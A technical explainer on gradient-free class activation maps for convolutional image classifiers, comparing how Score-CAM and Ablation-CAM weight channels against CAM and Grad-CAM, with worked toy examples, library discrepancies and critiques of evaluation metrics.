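# Gradient-free class activation maps: how channels are weighted, what it costs and why maps spread

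## How a class activation map is built, and why gradients were dropped

A class activation map is a heatmap that marks which regions of an image a convolutional neural network used to score that image for a given class. The network outputs a score for each class, but the scores don't show where in the image the evidence was. The map is an attempt to locate that evidence.

One early use of these heatmaps was finding bad training data. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search engine. It did well on other pictures from the same source but less well at test time, when its accuracy was 82%. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles because 78% of the doctors in the search results were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training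 set, accuracy on a more balanced test set reached 90%.

Most methods for drawing class activation maps share one formula and differ mainly in the weights they use. The first methods took the weights from the network's final layer or from gradients. Around 2019, a second family of methods appeared that gets the weights by running the network forward on altered inputs and measuring how the class score changes. These methods dropped gradients because of how gradients behave inside a network.

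### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. Each filter produces a two-dimensional grid called an activation map, which forms one channel of the layer. A_k stands for the activation map of channel k. In VGG-16, the network used in many experiments on these methods, the last convolutional layer has 512 channels. For a standard input of 224 × 224 pixels, each channel is a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so neighbouring cells are 16 pixels apart and the finished heatmaps look blurry.

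Between layers, most networks apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). It keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope is one for positive inputs and zero for negative inputs.

The part of the network after the chosen layer is the head. It turns the activation maps into one raw score per class, the logit, written z_c for class c. A softmax over the classes then converts logits into probabilities:

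p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_i exp(z_i)

The probabilities are positive and sum to one. A forward pass is a single run from image to scores. The target class is the class whose score someone wants to explain, and it need not be the highest-scoring class.

### One formula, several sources of weights

Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, reviewed 57 papers on such methods and give their common form, which with the usual ReLU reads:

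map = ReLU( Σ_k α_k A_k )

Here α_k is the channel weight, a single number that multiplies the whole activation map of channel k. Software then enlarges the sum to the size of the image. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain α_k, but also in which layer they use and how their inventors test them.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the original CAM (the conference version followed in 2016). They worked with networks that have a very simple head. Global average pooling replaces each activation map with the average of its cells, F_k, and one linear layer adds the averages up, so that z_c = Σ_k w_k F_k, where w_k is the learned weight connecting channel k to class c. An average is itself a sum over positions, and the two sums can change places:

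z_c = (1/Z) Σ_(i,j) [ Σ_k w_k A_k(i,j) ]

with Z the number of cells. The expression in square brackets is the map. The channel weight is simply α_k = w_k, and the values of the map average out to the logit exactly, apart from a constant bias term that Zhou and colleagues set to zero. With this head, then, the heatmap is a true breakdown of the score by location.

Class activation mapping required changing the network. Zhou and colleagues replaced the fully connected layers in three standard classifiers with pooling and a single linear layer, then retrained them. On ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, the error of their VGG network rose from 31.2% to 33.4%. The error of AlexNet, an older design, rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, but adding two convolutional layers recovered most of the lost accuracy.

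Grad-CAM removes the need for surgery. Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the logit with respect to every cell of an activation map, meaning the rate at which the logit would change if that cell's value changed slightly, and average over the cells:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_(i,j) ∂z_c / ∂A_k(i,j)

Grad-CAM works with any differentiable head and takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. If the head is average pooling followed by a linear layer, as the original CAM requires, every derivative in the sum equals w_k/Z, so their average does too. Grad-CAM then returns the original CAM up to a constant factor, which disappears when the software rescales the map for display. The standard VGG-16 has a deeper head with ReLUs, where the gradient gives only a linear approximation that is valid near the current activations, and the complaints against gradients are about this approximation.

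The outer ReLU in the common formula also comes from Grad-CAM; Zhou and colleagues' formula has none. Selvaraju and colleagues argued that negative regions of the sum probably belong to other classes in the picture. They tested the ReLU by drawing a box around the strongest region of each map and comparing it with the annotated object. The error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it.

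### Saturation

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) criticized gradient weights on two grounds in *Score-CAM*. The first, saturation, has become a standard reason for avoiding them. For example, in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) introduces the gradient-free methods as a response to noisy or vanishing gradients.

A function saturates when changes in its input barely change its output. The softmax saturates when a class's probability is near 0 or 1. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) gives the derivative of a class's probability p_c with respect to its own logit as p_c(1 − p_c). This derivative is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, about 0.01 at 0.99, and about 0.0001 at 0.9999, so the gradient shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

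It is less clear how much this hurts Grad-CAM, because the published method uses the logit. Selvaraju and colleagues altered an image so that VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer", the breed of the dog in the picture, a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. The map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use probabilities instead, and these are vulnerable. But the shrinking factor p_c(1 − p_c) is the same for every channel, so rescaling the map cancels it unless the values become so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

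Using logits also has a drawback. Adding the same quantity to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but if that quantity varies with the image, it changes the logits' gradients. Lerma and Lucas point out that two networks with identical probabilities around a given input could therefore have very different Grad-CAM maps. They generally favour using probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM that suffer from vanishing gradients. Dropping gradients does not by itself solve the problem, because a logit read from a forward pass still includes any quantity added to all the logits.

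Saturation inside the head is more serious, and using logits does not avoid it. For example, suppose a toy head computes z = 10 − ReLU(10 − a) from a single activation a. When a is 12, the ReLU receives −2 and outputs zero, so the logit is 10 and small changes in a do not change it. The gradient is therefore zero, and Grad-CAM would give this activation no weight, even though setting a to zero would lower the logit from 10 to 0.

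Wang and colleagues name this flat region of the ReLU as one source of the problem, but they do not measure how often it affects channel weights in a real network. As evidence, they show noisy gradients computed all the way back to the pixels. Grad-CAM stops at a late layer and averages the gradients over a whole channel, which should remove much of the noise.

### False confidence

Their second complaint is that the weights can rank channels in the wrong order. If one channel has a larger weight than another, a reader will assume that the image region it highlights matters at least as much. Wang and colleagues checked this by picking channels at random, enlarging each activation map to image size, keeping only the part of the image it highlighted, and recording how far the target score rose above the score of an all-zero input. In their printed example, three channels have Grad-CAM weights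 of 0.035, 0.027 and 0.021, but the first, which covers the head, raises the score least. They call this false confidence and suggest that vanishing gradients and the averaging step may both contribute to it.

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) also argues that averaging gradients can distort the weights. Its example has three activation maps of 80 cells each, which detect parts of an object in 15, 4 and 2 cells. If the gradient is one in those cells and zero elsewhere, Grad-CAM's weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The evidence is equally strong in every detecting cell, but the largest feature gets more than seven times the weight of the smallest, and the small ones fade from the map. The paper's proposed method keeps gradients but weights them cell by cell.

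The false-confidence example is weak evidence about real networks. It is one image with three channels, selected for display, and although Wang and colleagues write that counterexamples are easy to find, they give no count. The inference is also flawed, because a channel's weight is not its contribution. In the original CAM, where the decomposition is exact, channel k adds w_k F_k to the logit, so a channel with a large weight and a faint activation can add less than one with a smaller weight and a strong activation. The order of the weights can therefore differ from the order of the score increases without any error, which makes a mismatch weaker evidence than the name "false confidence" implies.

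The Grad-CAM paper has better evidence for the underlying worry. Selvaraju and colleagues compared their maps with occlusion maps, which record how the score changes as each patch of the image is covered. Over 2,510 images the rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 means the same ordering. They presented this as a success because the original CAM reached only 0.208, but the regions a gradient picks out still differ widely from the regions that change the score when covered. Some of this difference must come from the occlusion maps, which vary with the size of the patch.

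Gradient-free methods weight each channel by a measured change in the network's score. Score-CAM masks the image with a channel's activation map and uses the score of the masked image as the weight. *Ablation-CAM* (Desai and Ramaswamy, 2020) uses the amount the score drops when the channel is removed. Both methods run the network about once per channel, which Cai estimates typically takes hundreds of times as much computation as a gradient method.

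### How researchers score a map

There is no correct map to compare these maps with, so papers on these methods use a few substitute measures to judge whether the extra computation produces a better map. Most of these measures test whether the highlighted pixels affect the network's output. The pointing game compares the map with a human annotation of where the object is.

Average Drop comes from Chattopadhyay and colleagues. They multiply the image by its map, so that mostly the highlighted parts remain, and run the network again. If Y is the probability of the class on the full image and O is its probability on the masked image, the drop for that image is max(0, Y − O)/Y. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a drop of 50%, and a rise counts as zero. Average Drop is the mean of these drops over all images, expressed as a percentage, and lower is better.

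Average Increase, from the same paper, is the percentage of images for which O is greater than Y, which can happen when the background was distracting. Higher is better. Figures for either measure are hard to compare across papers because procedures vary. For example, Wang and colleagues blank out half the pixels of every image before the second run. Bad maps can also score well on both measures. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) reports a deliberately fake map with an Average Drop below 1%.

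Deletion and insertion curves use a map's ranking of the pixels. Deletion removes pixels from most to least important, 1% of the image at a time in the Score-CAM paper, and plots the class probability after each step. A small area under the curve is good because it means the probability depended on the pixels removed first. Insertion adds pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred image until it is complete, so a large area is good.

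The energy-based pointing game measures the share of a map's total value that falls inside the object's bounding box, the rectangle that annotators drew around it. The older pointing game checked only whether the map's highest point hit the object. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the new version, left out images in which the object takes up more than half the picture. On those images, a map with the same value everywhere would score above 50%.

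## Weighting a channel by the score of the masked image

Score-CAM weights a channel by the score of the masked image. Wang and colleagues designed it to connect class activation maps with an older family of methods that hide parts of an image and record how the score changes. RISE, one of those older methods, uses random masks. Score-CAM uses the network's own activation maps as masks, since each already marks out a region.

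### The procedure

1. Run the network on the image and store the activation maps of one convolutional layer. Wang and colleagues prefer the last such layer but allow any.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image.
3. Rescale each enlarged map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This gives the mask for channel k: H_k = (A_k − min A_k) / (max A_k − min A_k), where A_k is the enlarged map.
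4. Multiply the image by the mask, pixel by pixel.
5. Run the network on the masked image and read the target class's score, s_k.
6. Run the network on a baseline image and subtract its score, b.
7. Turn the differences s_k − b into channel weights α_k.
8. Multiply each activation map by its weight, add up the results, apply the ReLU and enlarge the sum for display.

Multiplying a pixel by zero in step 4 turns it a warm mid-grey, not black. Before an image enters the network, standard preprocessing subtracts the average colour of the training photographs and divides by a standard deviation, so zero represents that average colour. A mask value of 0.5 halves a pixel's distance from this grey, which makes half-hidden regions look washed out. The paper's baseline image is all zeros, so it is plain grey.

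Wang and colleagues use graded masks because they want to score a region of the image, and an on/off mask suits single pixels better. But a mask with many intermediate values leaves much of the picture faintly visible. In *ScoreCAM++*, Mitra, Sukul and colleagues (2025) change this step by passing the enlarged activation map through a function that suppresses its lower values. They report consistently better maps than Score-CAM's.

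Rescaling discards how strongly a channel responded. If two channels have patterns of the same shape, they get the same mask, and so the same weight, even if one peaks at 0.1 and the other at 50. Step 8 uses the original activation maps, which keep the difference in strength, so the weaker channel still adds little to the result.

Score-CAM weights a channel by the image region its activation map outlines, not by how the head uses the channel. Suppose two channels respond in exactly the same place, one to a feature that raises the dog score and the other to a feature that lowers it. Their masks are identical, so Score-CAM gives them the same weight, whereas the original CAM would give them weights of opposite sign.

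### A worked example

This example uses a toy network with two classes, dog and cat, and a layer of four channels, each with a four-cell activation map. The picture shows a dog. One cell covers its face, one its body, one the grass and one the sky. The target class is dog, and all the numbers are invented.

| Channel | Activation in the face, body, grass and sky cells | Dog logit of masked image | Cat logit of masked image | Dog probability |
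|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Body | 2, 5, 1, 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Grass | 0, 0, 4, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Sky | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.27 |

The body channel's values range from 1 to 5, so rescaling turns 2, 5, 1, 1 into 0.25, 1, 0, 0. Its mask keeps the body at full contrast, reduces the face to a quarter of its contrast, and hides the rest.

The grey baseline image gets a logit of 1 for each class. The increases in the dog logit are therefore 4 for the face, 3 for the body, 1 for the grass and −1 for the sky. With these increases used directly as weights, the face cell of the map is 4 × 4 + 3 × 2 = 22. The body cell is 3 × 5 = 15 and the grass cell is 3 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 7. The sky cell is 3 × 1 − 1 × 4 = −1, which the ReLU sets to zero. Dividing by the largest value gives 1 for the face, 0.68 for the body, 0.32 for the grass and 0 for the sky.

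### How the score becomes a weight

The example used the increases as weights, which is one of several ways to read step 7. Wang and colleagues describe the step three times, and the descriptions are inconsistent.

Their formal definition (Definition 5) sets α_k = s_k − b, as above. Their pseudocode (Algorithm 1) puts the increases through a channel softmax:

α_k = exp(s_k − b) / Σ_j exp(s_j − b)

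According to comments in the pseudocode, the scores are logits and the weights should sum to one. In section 3.2, on normalization, the paper describes the weight as a "post-softmax value", in contrast to the pre-softmax logit. That wording would normally mean a class probability, which comes from a softmax over classes. The formal definition is also ambiguous because the paper's notation defines the network's output as a probability distribution. The increase could therefore be in probability or in the logit.

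The stated reason for normalizing is that scores from separate runs of the network can differ greatly in size, so relative values are safer than absolute ones. The evidence is a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The map for the cat highlighted both animals when the weights were logits, but separated them when the softmax was used.

Either softmax could produce that result. Under a softmax over classes, a visible dog lowers the probability of "cat", so channels that outline the dog get low weights for "cat". A softmax over channels has no competition between classes, but it shrinks the weight of any channel whose logit is a few points below the highest. The picture doesn't show which softmax Wang and colleagues used, and neither do their other experiments, since the paper says only that they all use post-softmax values.

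Later papers differ on how Score-CAM weights a channel. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) defines the method with the channel softmax. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, 2021) describes the weight as the plain difference in confidence between the masked image and the baseline.

Software libraries differ too. The readme reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Official implementation of Score-CAM in PyTorch* lists several implementations by other programmers, and four of the libraries it names split two against two:

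- **pytorch-grad-cam.** In an older release, the file that implements the method of Wang and colleagues applies a channel softmax to the target scores and subtracts no baseline.
- **TorchCAM.** Fernandez, in *Source code for torchcam.methods.activation*, also applies a channel softmax to logits, but first subtracts the logit of the original, unmasked image. The formula in the documentation subtracts the score of a baseline image.
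- **InterpretDL.** The code of InterpretDL uses the class probability of the masked image as the weight, with no baseline and no channel softmax.
- **tf-keras-vis.** The code of tf-keras-vis applies a softmax over classes to the network's output and uses the target class's value as the weight, again with no baseline and no channel softmax.

The next table shows the weights and map for the dog example under each version. Values are in the order face, body, grass, sky, and each map is divided by its largest value.

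| Weight | Where it appears | Channel weights | Finished map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in logit | Formal definition, read with logits | 4, 3, 1, −1 | 1, 0.68, 0.32, 0 |
| Increase in probability | Formal definition, read with probabilities | 0.48, 0.45, 0, −0.23 | 1, 0.80, 0.16, 0 |
| Channel softmax over logits | Pseudocode, pytorch-grad-cam, TorchCAM | 0.70, 0.26, 0.035, 0.005 | 1, 0.39, 0.12, 0.08 |
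| Class probability | InterpretDL, tf-keras-vis | 0.98, 0.95, 0.50, 0.27 | 1, 0.82, 0.51, 0.35 |
| Channel softmax over probabilities | pytorch-grad-cam or TorchCAM, if the network ends in a softmax | 0.32, 0.32, 0.20, 0.16 | 1, 0.82, 0.58, 0.49 |

Every version gives the face the highest value, but the rest of the map varies a good deal. The sky is missing from the maps made by versions that subtract a baseline and keep negative weights. In the bottom row, the sky reaches half the value of the face, although on its own it scored worse than a grey picture. If a study reports results for "Score-CAM" without naming the library and version, readers can't tell which of these maps it tested.

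The channel softmax is very sensitive to the scale of the scores. The ratio between two weights is exp(s_i − s_j), so one weight is 2.7 times the other when their logits differ by 1, and 148 times when they differ by 5. If the logits of the masked images are far apart, a few channels will contribute nearly all of the map.

When the scores are probabilities, the same formula instead gives all channels similar weights. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so no weight can be more than about 2.7 times another. In a layer of 512 channels, one channel can get at most about 0.5% of the total weight, compared with 0.2% if all were equal. The map is then close to a plain average of the activation maps, whatever the target class. A user can cause this accidentally by giving pytorch-grad-cam or TorchCAM a network whose last layer is already a softmax.

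The same mistake flattens the weights in tf-keras-vis, where such a network gets a softmax over classes twice, so the largest weight is again at most 2.7 times the smallest. If the network has a single output, every weight is 1, because the softmax of one number is always 1. This probably explains a bug report by amirro1 (2024), *scorecam seems to be weighting all feature maps equally*. The scores of the masked images varied, but the softmax line set every weight to 1, which makes the map an unweighted sum.

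Among the smaller differences between the libraries, the one that matters most is how they handle a channel that the ReLU has set entirely to zero. For such a channel, the rescaling formula divides zero by zero. InterpretDL leaves the map unscaled, and tf-keras-vis adds a tiny constant to the divisor. The older pytorch-grad-cam file does not handle this case, so the channel's masked image consists of undefined values and its score is undefined too. Because the channel softmax divides every weight by a sum that includes this score, one all-zero channel can make the entire map undefined.

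TorchCAM also rescales each activation map before enlarging it, whereas the paper enlarges it first. Interpolation can then leave the mask's highest value slightly below 1, which should rarely matter.

### The baseline score cancels

Two of the libraries apply a channel softmax, but one subtracts nothing from the scores and the other subtracts the score of the full image. Both get the same weights as the pseudocode, because the subtracted score b is the same for every channel:

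exp(s_k − b) / Σ_j exp(s_j − b) = exp(−b) exp(s_k) / [exp(−b) Σ_j exp(s_j)] = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The factor exp(−b) appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. In the dog example, suppose the full image has a dog logit of 7. TorchCAM's differences are then −2, −3, −5 and −7, while the pseudocode's are 4, 3, 1 and −1. Both sets give weights of 0.70, 0.26, 0.035 and 0.005.

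A softmax over channels cancels the baseline score, so the choice of baseline image doesn't affect the map. Black, grey, blurred and random images all give the same result, and the run that scores the baseline is unnecessary. For the same reason, it is harmless to use the original image as the baseline, an option Taimeskhanov and colleagues note in their definition.

A channel whose region lowers the score below the baseline also loses its negative sign and gets a small positive weight. If the activation maps come after a ReLU, every term in the final sum is then zero or more, so the outer ReLU is redundant, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out.

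Without the channel softmax, the baseline does matter. The sum in step 8 splits into two parts:

Σ_k (s_k − b) A_k = Σ_k s_k A_k − b Σ_k A_k

Raising b subtracts more of the total activation from every part of the map, and the ReLU sets any negative values to zero. If the baseline logit in the example were 0 instead of 1, the map would be 1, 0.71, 0.43 and 0.14 instead of 1, 0.68, 0.32 and 0, so the sky would reappear. In this version b works like a threshold, and changing the baseline image moves it.

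The paper also uses the baseline inconsistently. It defines an increase in confidence by starting from the baseline image and inserting one piece of the real image. Score-CAM instead multiplies the real image by a mask, so hidden pixels become zero whatever the baseline is. The two procedures agree only for an all-zero baseline, which Wang and colleagues used. Using a blurred baseline consistently would also require filling the hidden regions with the blurred image. The baseline would then affect each s_k separately, so the channel softmax would no longer cancel its effect.

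The cancellation removes only what all the channels share, so it leaves the shift that Lerma and Lucas warned about, a quantity that varies with the image and is added to every class logit. In *Beyond Softmax*, Oh and Noh count this shift among the distortions that most class activation maps inherit from softmax classifiers. It can affect Score-CAM because each channel has its own masked image and so can have a different shift. Suppose the toy network added 2 to both logits for the face image and changed nothing else. The dog probability for that image would stay at 0.98, but the channel softmax would raise the face's weight from 0.70 to 0.95.

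Class probabilities avoid the shift, but they barely separate strong channels at the top of the scale. The face and body channels differ by one point in the logit but by only 0.03 in probability. For a class with a low score, the probabilities may all be tiny.

### The original results

Wang and colleagues tested Score-CAM on a pretrained VGG-16 with images from the ImageNet validation set. They measured Average Drop and Average Increase on 2,000 randomly selected images, and averaged the insertion and deletion scores over 2,000 images. For the energy-based pointing game, they used 500 images that each had a single bounding box for the target class and an object that filled at most half the frame. They compared Score-CAM with the two gradient methods, with RISE, and with Mask, which searches for a small region that determines the score.

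| Measure | Mask | RISE | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Drop (lower is better) | 63.5% | 47.0% | 47.8% | 45.5% | 31.5% |
| Average Increase (higher is better) | 5.29% | 14.0% | 19.6% | 18.9% | 30.6% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | – | – | 0.357 | 0.346 | 0.386 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | – | – | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.077 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 56.1% | 36.3% | 48.1% | 49.3% | 63.7% |

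Score-CAM has the best figure in every row, but the margins vary. Its Average Drop is about a third lower than Grad-CAM's, while its insertion score is only 8% higher. The paper gives no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether the smaller gaps are reliable.

The large gap in Average Drop is the least surprising because the test and Score-CAM both score masked images. The test masks the image with the finished map, while Score-CAM masks it with each activation map to choose the weights. This gives Score-CAM an advantage on the test, whether or not it describes the network's reasoning better. The pointing game doesn't have this problem because it relies on human annotations.

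The result for RISE suggests another explanation for the pointing-game score. RISE and Score-CAM both weight masks by the scores of masked images, but RISE put only 36.3% of its map inside the box. A major difference is that Score-CAM makes its masks from late-layer activation maps, which already tend to gather on objects. Much of its lead over RISE may therefore come from these maps, with the weights adding less. The paper's comparisons don't include an obvious control, a map that gives every channel the same weight.

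Wang and colleagues also tested whether Score-CAM's map depends on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and the map changed, as it should. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ also passed this sanity check, so it gives no reason to prefer one of the three. In another example, a VGG-16 gave a noisier map when its accuracy on a task was 22.0% than after further training had raised it to 90.1%.

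### Masked images are unlike the training images

A masked image shows a patch of a photograph that fades into flat grey. The network was trained on whole photographs, and that training did not determine how it should score such an image. The score s_k may therefore reflect both the evidence for the class in the visible region and the effect of an unfamiliar input. If that effect is large, the weights are a poor measure of the evidence.

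Masking's own effect on the score is a problem mainly because it differs between masks. The channel softmax would cancel a constant effect, and subtracting the baseline would remove it from the raw increases to the extent that a plain grey image produces the same effect. A channel that is active over most of the image leaves a nearly normal photograph, while a channel with one small peak leaves a spot in a grey field. The broad mask will often score higher, partly because it keeps more evidence and partly because the result looks more like a photograph, and these two causes can't be separated from the score alone.

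This could give small features too little weight. An eye or a beak might be decisive when the rest of the animal is visible but score poorly on its own. Chattopadhyay and colleagues complained that Grad-CAM's averaging makes small features fade, and Score-CAM may have a similar problem for a different reason.

Wang and colleagues do not address the objection, but some of their choices make it less serious. Grey is a milder replacement than black because, after preprocessing, it sits exactly at the average, while a black pixel lies about two standard deviations below. Graded masks also avoid sharp borders, which a network could treat as the outline of an object. The masked image is still abnormal, however, and the grading itself introduces unusual washed-out regions.

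In their tests, blanking out half the pixels raised the class probability for 30.6% of the images, so VGG-16 can evidently still classify many partly grey photographs. This is only indirect evidence about single-channel masks, because the finished map combines hundreds of channels and probably leaves a more recognizable picture than one channel's mask does. Average Drop, insertion and deletion also rely on altered images, so a network that reacted oddly to grey areas could distort both the map and its evaluation.

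The pointing game is better evidence here because its grading step doesn't alter the image. If the scores of masked images were mostly noise, Score-CAM would have no obvious reason to beat Grad-CAM by 15.6 percentage points. But there is again no equal-weights control, so Score-CAM's 63.7% doesn't prove that those scores are informative. The activation maps might have done well with almost any positive weights.

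Another way to address the objection is to leave the image unmasked and switch off the channel inside the network, as Ablation-CAM does. The network then receives an ordinary photograph, but its head has to process a set of activation maps that perhaps no real image would produce.

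## Weighting a channel by the score lost when it is removed

Researchers studied networks by switching off parts of them before Desai and Ramaswamy used the idea to draw heatmaps. For example, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measured how far validation accuracy fell, overall and for each class, when one unit was removed. In Ablation-CAM, Desai and Ramaswamy remove one channel at a time for a single image and weight each channel by the score lost.

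### The procedure

1. Run the network on the image. Store the activation maps of the chosen layer and the target class's logit, y.
2. Set every cell of activation map A_k to zero and leave the other channels as they are.
3. Run the head on the altered activation maps and read the new logit, y_k.
4. Calculate the channel weight α_k = (y − y_k)/y.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every channel, then build the map with the common formula.

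A weight of 0.03 means that removing the channel lowered the logit by 3%. This test measures a channel's contribution even when its activation is saturated. The saturated activation in the first toy head had a gradient of zero, but removing it reduces the logit to zero, so its weight is 1.

After a ReLU, zero is an ordinary value for an activation map, since a channel outputs zero wherever it doesn't detect its feature. Removing a channel that is already zero everywhere doesn't change the score, so its weight is zero.

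If removing a channel raises the score (y_k > y), its weight is negative, so the channel subtracts from the map before the outer ReLU. Unlike Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM can therefore distinguish two channels that respond in the same place but change the score in opposite directions.

A closer equivalent of a gradient would be (y − y_k)/‖A_k‖, the score lost per unit of activation, where the norm ‖A_k‖ measures the overall size of the activation map. This norm is usually large compared with the change in one logit, so the slopes would be very small. Dividing by y instead gives a readable fraction.

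Dividing by y only rescales the map, because y is the same for every channel, and the rescaling for display cancels this. The norm differs between channels, so dividing by it would change their relative weights. If y is a logit, it can be negative, especially for classes to which the network assigns a low probability, and dividing by a negative y reverses the sign of every weight. Using the plain difference y − y_k would avoid this.

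Ablation-CAM uses logits because a class's probability can barely change even when the evidence for that class drops sharply. Suppose a network has a dog logit of 12 and a cat logit of 1, and removing a channel lowers the dog logit to 8. The dog logit falls by a third, but the dog probability only falls from 0.99998 to 0.9991. A probability can also fall because another class's logit rose. The drawback of logits, which Lerma and Lucas describe, is that a channel that raises all the logits equally gets a positive weight, although removing it would leave the probabilities unchanged.

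### When the head is linear

The drop has a simple form if the head consists of average pooling and one linear layer, as in the networks of Zhou and colleagues. The logit is then

y = Σ_k w_k F_k + bias

with F_k the channel's average activation and w_k its learned weight, as before. Setting A_k to zero makes F_k zero and leaves every other term alone, so

y − y_k = w_k F_k and α_k = w_k F_k / y

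The first forward pass already provides F_k and y, and w_k is stored in the network. No extra passes are needed.

The original CAM weights a channel by w_k alone, while Ablation-CAM's weight also has the channel's average activation as a factor. The activation map already contains the strength of the response, so multiplying it by this weight counts strength twice. For example, suppose two channels have w_k = 1 and activations of 8, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 2, 0, 0. Their averages are 2 and 0.5, so the first contributes four times as much to the logit. The original CAM gives the first two cells values of 8 and 2, the same ratio as the channels' contributions to the logit. Ablation-CAM's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which give values of 6.4 and 0.4, a ratio of 16 to 1.

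Dividing by a norm would have removed the extra factor F_k. If the norm is the sum of the channel's cells, it equals Z F_k, and the weight becomes w_k F_k / (Z F_k) = w_k / Z, which is the original CAM weight up to a constant.

With a nonlinear head, the drop in score is roughly the sum of gradient times activation over the channel's cells, as long as the head is close to linear between the full activation map and zero. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) makes a similar point, that removing filters one at a time is much like computing a discrete gradient. Ablation-CAM should therefore differ most from gradient methods where the head is strongly nonlinear.

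Desai and Ramaswamy expected Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM to perform almost equally on ResNet-50, because it has no fully connected layers before its final classifier. Grad-CAM is equivalent to the original CAM on such a network. The averages were close, with an Average Drop of 31.01% for Ablation-CAM and 31.70% for Grad-CAM. But Ablation-CAM had the smaller drop on 40.06% of images and Grad-CAM on 34.75%. Identical maps would tie, so the two methods must have kept different pixels on at least 74.81% of the images. The extra factor F_k explains why the maps differ.

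### The original tests

Desai and Ramaswamy tested the maps on ImageNet validation images. They kept only the 20% of pixels with the highest map values and ran the network again. The results for Average Drop were:

| Network | Head | Ablation-CAM | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Several fully connected layers | 76.38% | 80.65% |
| VGG-16 | Several fully connected layers | 41.52% | 45.15% |
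| Inception-v3 | Pooling and one linear layer | 23.91% | 24.24% |
| ResNet-50 | Pooling and one linear layer | 31.01% | 31.70% |

The advantage of weighting by removal is about four percentage points on the networks with deeper heads and less than one on the others. This is what we would expect if removal helps by dealing with nonlinearity in the head. On VGG-16, the advantage grows as the maps keep more of the image, to 4.5 points with 30% of the pixels and 5.8 with 50%.

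Keeping the same number of pixels for every method can change which one scores better. With equal areas, Grad-CAM++ had an Average Drop of 61.33% on VGG-16, much worse than Grad-CAM, although the Grad-CAM++ paper had reported that it was better. Desai and Ramaswamy attribute the reversal to the earlier test, which let each method keep a different area and so favoured larger maps. On AlexNet, however, Grad-CAM++ still beat Grad-CAM with equal areas, with an Average Drop of 78.16% against 80.65%.

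They also asked ten people to compare Ablation-CAM and Grad-CAM maps for 250 images. On average, a participant preferred Ablation-CAM for 130.8 images and Grad-CAM for 62.8, and rated the two the same for 56.4. However, people may favour maps that cover the object they expect to matter. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that detects tumours by a small cross printed on the X-rays. A user would probably reject a map that correctly highlighted the cross. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues also found that Average Drop had the lowest correlation with known correct maps of all the measures they compared.

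In the supplement to the Ablation-CAM paper, Desai and Ramaswamy imperceptibly altered a picture of a boxer dog until VGG-16's probability for "boxer" fell from 42% to 0.02%. The map for "boxer" still highlighted the dog, which they present as robustness. This may not be desirable, since the map hardly reflects a drastic change in the network's output.

Later comparisons by other researchers are mixed. *FD-CAM* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested eight methods on VGG-16. Ablation-CAM had the second-highest insertion score, 0.5502, compared with 0.5422 for Score-CAM and 0.5357 for Grad-CAM. In the older pointing game, Ablation-CAM did far worse, scoring 58.19% compared with 78.46% for Score-CAM and 81.20% for Grad-CAM.

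The pointing game used pictures from PASCAL VOC, many of which contain several kinds of object, and required a map for every class present. Li and colleagues suggest that removing a channel barely changes the score of a class with a low probability. Small changes alone shouldn't ruin a map, because rescaling restores their size. If their code divided by negative logits, the reversed signs could also have contributed, but they did not test this.

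### Two channels with the same evidence

Removing channels one at a time can miss evidence that several channels share. Suppose a network has two channels that both detect a dog's face, with activations a and b, and a grass channel with activation g. For simplicity, each activation map has a single cell. The head calculates the dog logit as

z = g + 10 − ReLU(10 − a − b)

With a = b = 10 and g = 2, the logit is 12. Either face channel alone can supply the full 10 points for the face, so removing one leaves the logit at 12. Removing both lowers it to 2.

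| Channel | Score lost when only this channel is removed | Score gained when only this channel is kept | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First face channel | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second face channel | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Grass | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 22 | 12 |

Ablation-CAM gives both face channels a weight of zero, so its map shows only the grass. Keeping one channel at a time gives weight to both, so the map includes the face but counts it twice. Score-CAM works similarly, but keeps a region of the image instead of a channel. Both face channels outline the face, so both masked images score highly.

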